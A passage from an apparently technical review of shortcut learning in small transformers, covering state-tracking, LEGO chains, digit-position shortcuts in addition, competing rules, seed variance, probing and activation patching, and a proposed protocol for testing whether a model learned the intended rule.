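| Switch | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
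| Line of nine positions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffling four objects | 17.6% | 27.1% | 72.5% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Shuffling five objects | 11.8% | 19.7% | 51.8% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

The theory puts the four-object and five-object systems in different classes, since a fixed number of layers is enough for four objects. In practice, the models needed almost as many layers for four objects as for five. The experiments cover only one length, so they cannot show how the required depth grows with length.

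The scores are also a more lenient measure than exact-match accuracy, because they average over the 100 positions of each sequence. Training was unstable, so the typical run often did considerably worse than the best one.

### When a parallel method becomes a shortcut

A shortcut in the sense of Liu and colleagues can be right on every input of the trained length. Counting flips is another correct method, as long as the MLP can tell odd from even for every possible count. If the model has learned odd and even only for the counts common in training, counting flips becomes a shortcut in the usual sense, a rule that fails on other valid inputs.

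Suppose each of the 100 tokens is equally likely to be "flip" or "leave". The number of flips is then usually close to 50, and only about 1 sequence in 62,000 has more than 70. Liu and colleagues trained on at most a million sequences, which would include about 16 of these. A model that guessed whenever the count passed 70 would lose almost no accuracy on an in-distribution test, but it would fail on an input made mostly of flips.

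The trained models showed this weakness. Their accuracy depended on the number of flips in the sequence and fell as the share of flips moved away from one half. It also dropped sharply on longer sequences, possibly because the models had never used the later positions. Liu and colleagues therefore shifted the position labels at random during training until every label had occurred, which helped but did not fix the problem. They present counting as a possible explanation because they did not fully work out what the trained models compute.

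An LSTM, a recurrent network that passes its state from each token to the next, made no errors on any of these tests. A transformer that wrote out each state and had a built-in bias toward recent tokens also made none. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train even a one-layer transformer to track states by writing them out. How far beyond the trained length it can go depends on the algebraic structure of the task.

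A newer design, from *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), gives a transformer a similar ability without written steps by feeding the result of each token back into the computation for the next. Without this feedback, the models stayed near chance at 64 tokens or more, both on the switch and on tracking five objects through a series of swaps. With feedback after every token, accuracy on 64 swaps was 100%. With feedback only after every fourth token, accuracy was still about 99% on the switch but fell to about 20% on the swaps. That fits the theory, since the model has to process the four tokens between updates in parallel, which is harder for the swaps than for the switch.

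### LEGO: the same switch with variables

LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations) is a task that Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*. It turns the switch into a puzzle with variables, whose definitions appear in random order:

c = −b; a = +1; d = +c; b = −a

The model has to give the value of every variable. A minus sign flips the value and a plus sign leaves it unchanged, so following the chain from a gives a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1.

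Zhang and colleagues compared two models that read the whole input at once. BERT has different parameters in every layer, while ALBERT repeats the same layer, like the looped models that chained facts. Both did well on new chains when they had trained on every variable. The researchers then used chains of 12 variables but trained the models only on the first six. BERT was only somewhat better than chance on the seventh variable, while ALBERT was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth and better than chance on the ninth.

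The models that failed on longer chains seemed to find the value at the end of the chain first, then work inwards from both ends. One way to find that last value is to count the minus signs. The example above has two, so the last variable must be 1, whatever the order of the others. If the chain continues beyond d, the same count gives the value of a different variable, so the rule would work only if the chain ended where it did in training.

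BERT could also handle longer chains if it had first trained on ordinary text or if its training chains varied in length. So sharing parameters between layers is not the only way to avoid the problem.

### Learning the same task under new names

In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) tested whether the difference between BERT and ALBERT affects what each model can learn next. They built three versions of the switch from the symmetries of a triangle. In the first, the states are "spin" and "mirror"; "reflect" swaps them and "val" leaves them unchanged. The other two use different pairs of states. The models trained on each version in turn, for 100 passes through 60,000 examples, without returning to earlier versions.

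On the first version, both models reached 100% accuracy on the fourth variable, the last one in the training chains. BERT was at chance, about 50%, on the fifth and sixth, while ALBERT generalised to both.

ALBERT then learned the second and third versions faster than the first and also improved on the longer chains. BERT benefited less from its earlier training, and one of its four runs failed to learn the new versions even at the trained length. ALBERT may have had the advantage because it had already learned to apply each step to the previous result and only needed to learn new names.

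Both models forgot the earlier versions. Their accuracy on those versions fell to nearly 0%, well below chance, probably because they now answered with the states of the newest version. Smaller six-layer models forgot almost nothing when the researchers kept 1% of the old examples in the training data.

### Is ALBERT running a loop?

Redman and colleagues believe that ALBERT has learned something like a loop, in which each pass through the layer finds the value of one more variable. As evidence, they note that ALBERT needed at least four layers to get the fourth variable right and at least six for nearly perfect accuracy on the fifth. BERT could learn the fourth variable with only two layers if it had enough attention heads, so it cannot have been finding one variable per layer.

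They also examined attention in six-layer models with one head per layer. In ALBERT, the tokens of each definition attended mainly to the definition before it, as a loop would require. In BERT's later layers, every output attended to the same token in the first definition.

Earlier, Zhang and colleagues had trained probes to read the value of each variable from each layer. In ALBERT, variables further along the chain became readable in later layers, at a more even rate than in BERT. This also suggests a loop, though the rate was not perfectly even.

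None of this shows that the answers depend on the loop, and Redman and colleagues say that a causal test is still missing. One test would be to replace the value of the third variable after the third pass and check whether the fourth changes accordingly.

ALBERT's solution also has limits. In another experiment, the versions shared a state, and the test chains moved between versions that the model had learned separately. The small ALBERT got about 35% of fifth variables right, only slightly better than chance. Mixing in old examples raised this to nearly 60%, compared with 85% for a model trained on the full task from the start. Training that gradually joined old and new versions into single chains brought ALBERT close to that level. BERT, given the same training, still did worse than a BERT trained on the full task, and Redman and colleagues conclude that BERT's early shortcut had become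 entrenched.

### From two-digit to three-digit sums

A shortcut can also be tied to a digit's position in a number. Lee and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on numbers of up to three digits randomly dropped a digit from four-digit numbers and treated them as three-digit ones. Another of their models, trained on numbers of up to seven digits, failed on eight-digit numbers.

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, tried to separate the causes of such failures. The training data contained all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056. These sums included all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, so a model could in principle learn everything it needed to add longer numbers. The first model had one layer and represented each token with only 16 numbers. It got 92% of the training sums right.

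Shintani then wrote the same sums with extra zeros, as in 049+007=0056, and accuracy fell to 0.08%. Four models that handled position differently, including one with no representation of position, also scored nearly zero. The only remedy that helped was adding sums in this layout to the training data, which raised accuracy to 44%.

This is weaker evidence about shortcuts than it seems, because the longer layout has 12 characters instead of 9 and the model had never trained on the last positions. The repaired model, however, was answering sums from its own training data and still got more than half wrong. Its accuracy in the old layout fell to 59%. The comparison also lacks a control that adds the same amount of data in the old layout, though the other models' near-zero scores suggest extra training would not be enough.

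**The hundreds digit as a carry flag.** After training on both layouts, models still failed on real three-digit sums. The training data suggest why:

| Sum | Carry into the hundreds | True hundreds digit |
|---|---|---|
| 049+007=0056 | 0 | 0 |
| 060+070=0130 | 1 | 1 |
| 241+320=0561 | 0 | 5 |
| 289+173=0462 | 1 | 4 |

The first two sums are of the kind the model trained on. For numbers below 100, the hundreds digit of the answer always equals the carry from the tens, so a rule that copies the carry is right on all the training data but wrong on nearly every sum of three-digit numbers. In training, the input numbers always had a 0 in the hundreds place, an extreme case of the poor coverage that also limited models of composed functions.

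To test this, Shintani added training examples targeted at the carries. A control received the same amount of extra data, but made of duplicates of sums it already had. The table gives the share of test sums with the first two digits of the answer right:

| Extra data | No carry into the hundreds | Carry into the hundreds | Carry into the thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0% | 4.1% |
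| Duplicates | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Targeted examples | 68.9% | 56.4% | 30.5% |

The scores from which the model computes its probabilities changed in the same way. Without the targeted examples, the digit that matched the carry scored far higher on average than the true digit, but adding them made the true digit score higher. The duplicates had no such effect, so the content of the extra data mattered, not just the amount.

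**Putting the digits back together.** The targeted examples barely improved whole answers. Exact-match accuracy was only 2.5 to 4.5%, because even when the first two digits were right, the last two were both right less than 10% of the time. Starting from a model whose carries were already repaired, Shintani compared four equally large sets of extra data:

| Extra data | No carry into the hundreds | Carry into the hundreds | Carry into the thousands |
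|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31.0% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| First digits only | 32.6% | 41.4% | 37.9% |
| Last digits only | 39.6% | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| Last digits together with the correct first digits | 54.1% | 70.0% | 58.5% |

These are exact-match scores. Practice on the last digits helped most when the correct first digits were included, so part of the difficulty was joining the two halves of an answer. A larger, two-layer model produced the same ranking and reached 72 to 75% with the best data. The control in this experiment scored far higher than the model with targeted carry examples had, so the two experiments are not one continuous training run.

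When the larger model got the first two digits right, almost all its remaining errors were in the tens digit alone. That digit was usually too low when no carry went into the hundreds and too high when one did. A last set of examples aimed at this error raised accuracy on sums with a carry into the thousands from 66% to 82%, compared with a control.

The controlled experiments show that a single score for three-digit addition combines several errors, each of which responds to different training. But every fix adds training examples closer to the test, so the study does not show that a model can generalize from two-digit to three-digit sums on its own. The order of the stages may also be specific to these very small models.

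### Longer tests can miss rare cases too

A model can also pass a test on longer inputs without having learned the rule. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) reports this for an older type of network that is not a transformer. The models trained on 20-digit numbers and got more than 99% of random 100-digit cases right. They typically failed when a carry had to travel more than 20 places, farther than any carry could travel in training.

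Long carries are very rare in random decimal sums. Since a carry passes only through columns that add up to 9, the chance that it gets through six given columns in a row is one in a million. Most of the models trained on decimal addition stopped being reliable after about six places.

*Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) looked for a similar pattern in transformers tested on 20-digit sums. Almost all the errors came from sums with at least three carries, two of them in a row. By calculation, about 98% of sums of uniformly drawn 20-digit numbers meet that condition, so this result would mean little if the test numbers were drawn that way. The position of the wrong digits is more informative. Wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, mostly in the two highest places.

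### Two rules that fit all the data

In the sums below 100, copying the carry fitted every training example as well as the true rule did. Data that fit both rules equally well can still influence which one a model learns, as Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) prove for a simpler task in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*.

In their task, a special token called the trigger appears twice, and the model must copy the token that followed it the first time. Here X is the trigger and the answer is b:

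k m r X b p s d X → b

In every training sequence, there are as many filler tokens before the first trigger as between the answer and the second trigger. The example has three in each place. Two rules therefore work perfectly:

- The content rule finds the earlier X and copies the token after it. This is what an induction head does.
- The positional rule copies the token in the middle. If the second X is at position T, the answer is at position (T + 1)/2, which is position 5 here.

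The rules differ when the two gaps are unequal:

k X b m r p s d X → b

The second X is again at position 9, so the positional rule copies the fifth token, r. The content rule still gives b.

### How varied distances favour the content rule

The positional rule needs a separate link for each sequence length. With three filler tokens in each gap, the model must learn to look from position 9 to position 5. With four, it must learn to look from position 11 to position 6. The content rule is the same for every length. If all training sequences have the same length, each one trains both rules equally. If the lengths vary, every sequence still trains the content rule, but each positional link is trained only on sequences of its own length.

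Kawata and colleagues measure this with the max-sum ratio:

R = max[ q(ℓ)/ℓ ] / Σ [ q(ℓ)/ℓ ]

Here ℓ is the number of filler tokens in each gap and q(ℓ) is the share of training sequences with that number. The numerator represents the strongest positional link, and the denominator represents the content rule. Dividing by ℓ accounts for the weaker signal from each token in a long sequence, since attention starts out spread evenly over the sequence. R is 1 if all the gaps are the same size and falls as they become more varied.

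The number of different triggers also matters. If X, Y and Z can all be triggers, the model has to learn the content rule for each one from about a third of the training examples, while a positional link works for all three.

The theorem states that the threshold for R is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of triggers. More exactly, there are two thresholds of that order. Below the lower one, the model learns the content rule and gets every arrangement right. Above the higher one, it fails on some arrangements. The theorem does not give the constants, but as an illustration one can set both thresholds to exactly 1/N:

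| Filler tokens per gap, all equally common | R | 2 triggers (threshold 0.50) | 5 triggers (threshold 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1.00 | Positional rule | Positional rule |
| 3 to 8 | 0.27 | Content rule | Positional rule |
| 3 to 15 | 0.18 | Content rule | Content rule |
| 20 to 25 | 0.19 | Content rule | Content rule |

For the second row, R is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) = 0.333/1.218, or about 0.27. Kawata and colleagues trained models with two triggers on the data in the first two rows. The link from position 9 to position 5 was much stronger than the content rule when the gaps were always 3, but weaker when they ranged from 3 to 8.

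The last row has six gap sizes, like the second, but its ratio is much lower because its gaps are longer and differ less in relative terms. But longer sequences take more compute to process. If compute grows with the square of ℓ, the way to bring R down to 1/N with the least compute is to use gaps of 1 to N, each with a frequency proportional to its size. For three triggers, gaps of 1, 2 and 3 would make up one sixth, one third and one half of the data. Every q(ℓ)/ℓ is then 1/6, so R is exactly 1/3.

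As with the stars and moons, no training example separates the two rules, because the gaps are always equal. The theorem shows that variety among examples that fit both rules can be enough to favour the intended rule.

The proof covers a highly simplified model. It has one layer, trains for a single large step on each of its two sets of parameters, and receives the identity of the preceding token as part of each input vector, whereas an ordinary transformer would have to learn to obtain that information. Kawata and colleagues therefore also trained a three-layer transformer in the usual way. Its accuracy on unequal gaps again rose as the training gaps became more varied, and it copied the middle token less often, but the change was more gradual than in the simplified model.

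This may help explain why BERT handled longer LEGO chains after training on chains of various lengths. It also suggests that adding just one more layout to the two-digit sums created little training pressure against rules tied to position. Neither experiment measured anything like the max-sum ratio, and the theorem does not apply directly to either task.

A diverse training set may also need to be large for a model to keep using the general method. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. When the set was small, the models memorised the processes. When it was large, they learned to estimate the probabilities from the sequence in front of them, which also works for new processes. When it was intermediate in size, they first learned this general method,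 then switched to memorising as training continued.

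## Which tests show that the rule was learned

A test is hard to judge when nobody knows which rule the model has learned. A hypothetical model that follows the two-digit rule exactly avoids this problem because its faults are known in advance. It compares four-digit numbers by their first two digits and answers "greater" whenever those digits are the same in both numbers. A good test should expose this model. The figures given for it below are calculated from the rule.

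### Finding the deciding cases

The two-digit model makes about 6 errors on 1,000 random pairs, but about 505 on 1,000 pairs that share their first two digits. Even ten pairs of the second kind would be enough for the test, since the model's chance of getting them all right is less than 1 in 1,000. Random pairs are a poor substitute because a model that compared three digits would answer 1,000 of them without an error more than half the time.

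*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "stress tests" for evaluations that go beyond the in-distribution test. A stratified evaluation scores groups of ordinary test examples separately. A shifted evaluation uses new examples from a different distribution, and a contrastive one modifies single inputs and checks how the output changes. Only about 11 of the 1,000 random pairs would share their first two digits, too few for a stratified evaluation to score that group precisely.

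Stratifying also works only if the experimenter picks the right property. If the experimenter grouped pairs by whether the first number is even, the two-digit model would score about 99.4% in both groups. Examining the model's errors is an easy way to find candidate properties. All six or so errors on random pairs would involve numbers that share their first two digits, although such pairs are rare.

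This task is small enough to test all 81 million pairs instead of a sample. The two-digit model would get 454,500 of them wrong. A perfect score would show that a model had learned the rule for four-digit numbers, but not that it had learned it for five-digit ones.

Perturbing the input shows which parts of it do not affect the model's answer. Changing the third digit of either number never changes the two-digit model's answer. But in most random pairs the first two digits already decide the answer, so a perfect model's answer would not change either. The test therefore has to use pairs in which the third digit matters, like the contrast pairs in the comparison experiments. An edit can also produce an input unlike anything in training, and the answer may change for that reason alone. A control edit, which changes the same number of tokens in an irrelevant place, helps to rule this out.

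### Choosing which combinations to hold out

A compositional test can fail to detect the two-digit rule. There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 combinations of leading digits, such as a number starting with 52 and one starting with 37. If an experimenter leaves a random tenth of these combinations out of training, the two-digit model still scores about 99.4% on them, because the leading digits rarely match. If the experimenter instead holds out combinations whose leading digits match, such as 52 with 52, the model scores 49.5%. Both tests use new combinations of familiar parts, but the second is the only one where the shortcut and the true rule often give different answers.

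Ito and colleagues propose a systematic way to choose such splits for arithmetic expressions. They draw each expression as a graph of operations and measure its size (the number of connections) and its depth (the longest path from an input to the result). For example, the equivalent expressions x(y + z) and xy + xz have sizes 4 and 6. The training and test sets can then differ in one property at a time, such as size, depth or the number of variables. Adding more numbers to a sum makes its graph larger and deeper, but making the numbers longer leaves the graph unchanged.

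Under a strong definition of generalisation, a model has generalised only if it succeeds on every split whose training data contain all the necessary elements and operations. No experiment can try every split, so success on one is evidence only that the model can handle that kind of new combination. The experimenter must also choose the split before training and check that the training data contain no combinations equivalent to those being tested. Such equivalents distorted tests of composed functions.

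### Learning curves and the choice of score

Subskill curves come from running the stratified test on many checkpoints. For a model that ended up with the two-digit rule, accuracy would reach 100% on pairs that differ in the first or second digit and stay near 50% on pairs that first differ in the third. The curves would show whether accuracy on the third-digit pairs had been flat for a long time or was starting to improve. They would not show whether it would improve later, because grokking can produce a skill very late in training. They also cover only the subskills that the experimenter thought to test.

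The score that a curve plots can make gradual learning look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear abruptly as language models grow. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, exact-match scores jump while the loss and the probabilities of individual tokens improve smoothly. The same arithmetic applies to training curves. If a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others, its exact-match accuracy is:

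| Accuracy per digit | Four-digit answers | Eight-digit answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 24% | 6% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% |

Accuracy can jump even more sharply when the answer is a single token. Suppose that, on every pair that shares two leading digits, a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.49 and a wrong answer 0.51. If it always writes the more probable answer, its accuracy on these pairs is 0%. When the probability of the right answer rises to 0.51, accuracy becomes 100%, but the loss falls only from 0.71 to 0.67.

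According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), jumps can persist under a different metric as bimodal results across random seeds, with some runs having the ability and others lacking it. The average over such runs can rise smoothly even if no single run does. Averaging over examples can also hide a jump. Ignoring the last two digits raises a model's average loss by only about 0.008, so the overall loss curve would barely move even if the model learned to use them in one step. Plotting each subskill and each run separately, with the loss beside the accuracy, is therefore safer.

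### Repeating the training

A stress test on one trained model doesn't show whether another training run would give the same result. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with similar held-out scores. They distinguish this from a structural fault, in which the shortcut helps on the training distribution itself. For example, a network that diagnosed skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around the suspicious ones. Models trained in the same way should share a structural fault, whereas a fault due to underspecification can vary with the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues found such variation in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

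In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They varied only the order of the examples and the starting parameters of the final classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the in-distribution test. The researchers then tested them on pairs of sentences with subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, so even the best model was only modestly better than chance, which is 50%.

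*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up on the same 100 models. The models that generalised better and those that relied on shared words lay in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are low-loss regions separated by higher loss. This makes it less likely that the shortcut models were at an earlier stage of the same solution.

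Some of the spread between runs may be noise from a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the paper estimates that this would be only 0.21 with unlimited test examples. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from real differences between runs. The 66-point range on the swapped sentences is much too wide to be noise of this kind.

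The number of runs needed to detect a shortcut depends on how common it is. If one run in five learns the shortcut, there is a 51% chance that none of three runs will learn it and an 11% chance that none of ten will.

### When two rules agree on all the training data

Uniform training data for number comparison contain some pairs on which the two-digit rule fails. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, studied a case without any such examples. They trained transformers with 26 million parameters on lists of statements that give values to the attributes of various entities. The model then has to give the latest value of one attribute. In training, each outdated value appears several times and the current value only once, so "take the most recent value" and "take the rarest value" always give the same answer. To separate the two rules, Liao and Liang edited the lists, as in this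 simplified example:

| Version | Colours stated for one box, in order | Most recent | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | red, red, red, blue | blue | blue |
| Edited | red, blue, blue, blue | blue | red |

They then measured the share of lists on which the edit made red more probable relative to blue. A share near 1 means the model favours rare values, a share near 0 means it favours repeated values, and a share near 0.5 means the edit has no consistent effect.

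They trained three runs in each of 25 settings, which differed in the number of repetitions and in the distance from the last update to the question. All 75 runs reached at least 99.9% accuracy on ordinary lists, but in 13 settings the measured share differed by more than 0.3 between runs. In the most extreme setting, the shares were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977, while the sampling error within a run was about 0.025. A researcher who trained only one of these models could have confidently drawn opposite conclusions depending on the seed.

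The results also depended on when the models were measured. Before the models learned to look up the right attribute, many copied the value at a fixed distance from the end of the list. In 32 of the 75 runs, the last measurement before the model learned the lookup indicated a strong preference for repeated values. In one run, this preference lasted for about 7,000 more steps and then reversed, while accuracy stayed at 100%.

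The data seem to influence which cue a model favours, as Kawata and colleagues found for the positional rule, though they do not determine it for a single run. In Liao and Liang's experiments, the share averaged over runs and distances rose from 0.48 with 3 repetitions to 0.96 with 12, then fell to 0.88 with 16. Their conclusion that the data determine when a mechanism appears but not which one therefore goes further than these averages support. Some of the spread may come from stopping training too early, since doubling the training schedule changed the share by up to 0.55.

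The measure uses the model's output probabilities, so it shows which cue affects the answer but not how the model represents that cue. It also counts every shift, however small, so a run could score 0.977 without giving a wrong answer on any of the edited lists.

### What a probe adds

A probe might read the third digit perfectly from the two-digit model's activations even if the model doesn't use that digit to answer. The digit is part of the input, and attention may carry it to the position where the model answers. Even an untrained network passes on much of its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a BERT model with random parameters.

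A powerful probe can also memorise the task. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones:

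| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score about equally well on the real task. The large MLP's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe does nearly as well on meaningless tags.

Researchers disagree about what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task, unlike a real language task, is best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. Low selectivity is a useful warning, but it does not show whether the probe used relevant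 structure, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out.

Later work adapts the control to the most likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate successful activations from failed ones in written reasoning. A probe could do well by learning only which positions in the text usually succeed. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in one language model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

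High selectivity doesn't show that the model itself computes what the probe predicts. Suppose an activation of the two-digit model contains the tens digits of both numbers, and a linear probe is trained to predict whether the first digit is larger. The probe can subtract the second digit from the first, and the result is positive exactly when the first is larger. Random labels for the 100 possible pairs of digits would be much harder for a linear probe to fit, so selectivity would be high even though the comparison takes place in the probe and not in the model.

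### What patching adds

Patching would show that the two-digit model does not use the third digit. For the pairs (5293, 5281) and (5273, 5281), the right answers are "greater" and "smaller", but the two-digit model answers "greater" both times. If an experimenter copies the activation for the 9 in 5293 into the run on 5273, the model's answer stays the same. In a model that had learned the rule, the same patch, if made early enough, should change the answer from "smaller" to "greater".

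No effect is weaker evidence when it comes from a single component, since others may do the same job. An effect can mislead as well, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed for subspace patching. This method replaces an activation only along a chosen direction v:

patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v

Here a is the activation from the other run, b is the original activation, and v has length 1. Suppose an activation of the two-digit model has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the third digit is high and −1 when it is low, but no later part of the network uses it. The second can change the answer but is always 0 in normal runs. The activation is therefore (1, 0) with a high digit and (−1, 0) with a low one.

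Suppose we now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations differ by √2 in this direction, so the patch adds (1, 1) to the low digit's activation, changing it from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1 and the answer may change, as if the model had been using the third digit. The patch has activated what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2. The model's task was to finish sentences about two people. If Mary and John are out shopping and the sentence breaks off just as John hands some milk to someone, the next word should be "Mary". The direction seemed to encode the order of the names, although it was in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing. They also found a more trustworthy direction for the same information elsewhere in the model and confirmed its role with further experiments.

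*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part of it that later weights ignore and checking whether the patch still works. In a toy network that copies its input, one hidden unit carries the whole signal. Wu and colleagues calculate that the patch on this unit would lose 80% of its effect, so a direction that both sides accept would fail the test. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patches in the MLP layers produced the expected name at most 4.2% of the time.

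The first objection shows that the test is unreliable, but both sides still accept that a patch can work through a direction that is inactive in normal runs. Changing the input is one way to check for this. If changing the third digit in the input never affects the answer, a patch that does affect it shows something the network could do, not how it normally compares numbers. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" suggests a broader precaution, repeating the whole analysis on a network of the same design with random parameters. It cites studies in which methods for finding circuits also returned plausible explanations for random networks.

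### A circuit in a model that generalises

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, combined several of these methods on a small transformer that does well on a compositional test. Each problem defines some symbols as colours and gives examples of functions that rearrange them:

A = red; B = blue; D = pink; B S D = pink blue pink

The model must then work out A S B. In the example, the function S outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again, so the answer is blue red blue. The model scored 94% on 2,000 problems whose combinations of symbols and functions did not appear in training.

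Tang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, disabling attention heads at each stage to find which ones supplied the information that the next stage needed. The circuit they describe uses argument positions. It encodes that "pink" in the example came from the second argument, identifies B as the second argument in the question, and outputs B's colour.

To test this account, Tang and colleagues swapped the position information of A and B inside the model. As predicted, the main output head then attended to blue where it had attended to red. Randomly shuffling the position information had no such systematic effect. The swap reduced accuracy from 94% to 76%, so most answers were still correct. Tang and colleagues attribute this to other heads with overlapping functions, and removing any single head did little harm. The circuit therefore contributes to the model's answers but doesn't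 fully control them.

Linear probes trained to identify the function did no better than chance anywhere in the model. This is consistent with the model using positions and storing no separate description of each function, but linear probes could also miss a nonlinear code. A second model with more layers and fewer heads scored 96.0% and contained a similar circuit, so the circuit is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

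The same model's performance fell to chance when Tang and colleagues made a very simple change to the input, writing S A B instead of A S B. The function symbol, S, had always come second in training, so it is debatable whether the test was fair. But the result limits what the model can be said to have learned, and finding it did not require analyzing the circuit.

### A minimal test protocol

For a small model on an artificial task, these steps are roughly in order of increasing effort. The experimenter should choose the combinations for step 6 before any training.

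1. Run the ordinary test, score each subskill separately and read the errors. If the set of possible inputs is small enough, test them all.
2. Write down simple rules that would also explain the score. For each one, generate a few hundred valid inputs on which it disagrees with the true rule.
3. Change one part of the input at a time, in cases where the change should alter the answer and in cases where it should not. Include control edits of the same size.
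4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on saved checkpoints, and record the loss as well as the accuracy.
5. Train at least ten models with different seeds and report every run.
6. Train on data without the chosen combinations, after checking that no equivalent ones remain. Use several seeds here too.
7. Use probes with suitable controls to find where the model might hold the relevant information, then patch it. Compare the effect with that of changing the input, and repeat the analysis on a random network.

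Steps 1 to 3 need only one trained model and would be enough to reveal the two-digit rule. A claim that a training method reliably produces the true rule also needs step 5, and a claim about new combinations needs step 6. Step 7 is necessary only for claims about how the model computes its answers. It can take more effort than all the retraining, because tiny models train quickly, while tracing a circuit, as Tang and colleagues note, still takes a great deal of human work.

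## How far the findings apply to large language models

Most of the models in these experiments are tiny. Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized model from 2024, has about 750 times as many parameters as Zhao and colleagues' standard model. The experimenters also controlled their models' training data. Developers of large language models rarely publish theirs, so an outsider cannot be sure that a chosen combination is new to the model.

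Large models usually write out their reasoning. Small models that did so could apply familiar functions in new orders, while models that answered directly scored 0%. Findings about models that answer directly therefore matter mainly for what a large model must work out between one written token and the next. Many large models can also run programs to do arithmetic outside the network, but they still have to decide what to calculate.

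### Word problems with extra clauses

To look for similar brittleness in language models, Zhao and colleagues took 50 questions from GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. All of them involve adding several numbers, and the researchers lengthened each one by one to six clauses. For example, one question asks how many crayons there are in 6 boxes of 8, 7 boxes of 5 and one box of 11. An extra clause adds 4 boxes of 6:

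(6 × 8) + (7 × 5) + 11 = 94

(6 × 8) + (7 × 5) + 11 + (4 × 6) = 118

Accuracy fell as questions grew longer in all ten open models tested, including three built for mathematics. These models date from 2024 and have between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest current models.

Part of the decline may come from errors adding up. At a 2% error rate per term, accuracy would fall from 94% with three terms to 83% with nine. Some of the longer questions also involve much larger numbers. In one, each flock of sheep is a multiple of the next, and six extra clauses raise the correct total from 260 to 327,720. The models may have failed there because the arithmetic was harder.

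The errors themselves are more informative. Models sometimes left a term out of the final sum or counted one twice, which Zhao and colleagues compare to the mixing errors of their sorting model. In one case, the model listed the right terms:

64 + 256 + 32 + 32 + 16 + 48 + 64 + 48 + 32 = 592

The language model then added the numbers one at a time, counted the last 48 twice and reached 640. The list contains 48 twice, so the model may have lost its place, as the sorting model seemed to do when two numbers shared a tens digit, but this is a guess from a single example. Zhao and colleagues do not say how often each error occurred, and some errors, such as confusing pills per week with pills per day, have no counterpart in sorting. They also say the test does not prove that language models use the same mechanisms as the small transformers in the study.

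### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) directly examined the mechanism in four pretrained models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, focusing on Llama 3 8B. The models answered calculations such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps. Llama 3 reads every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so findings about the order in which small models learn digits do not carry over directly.

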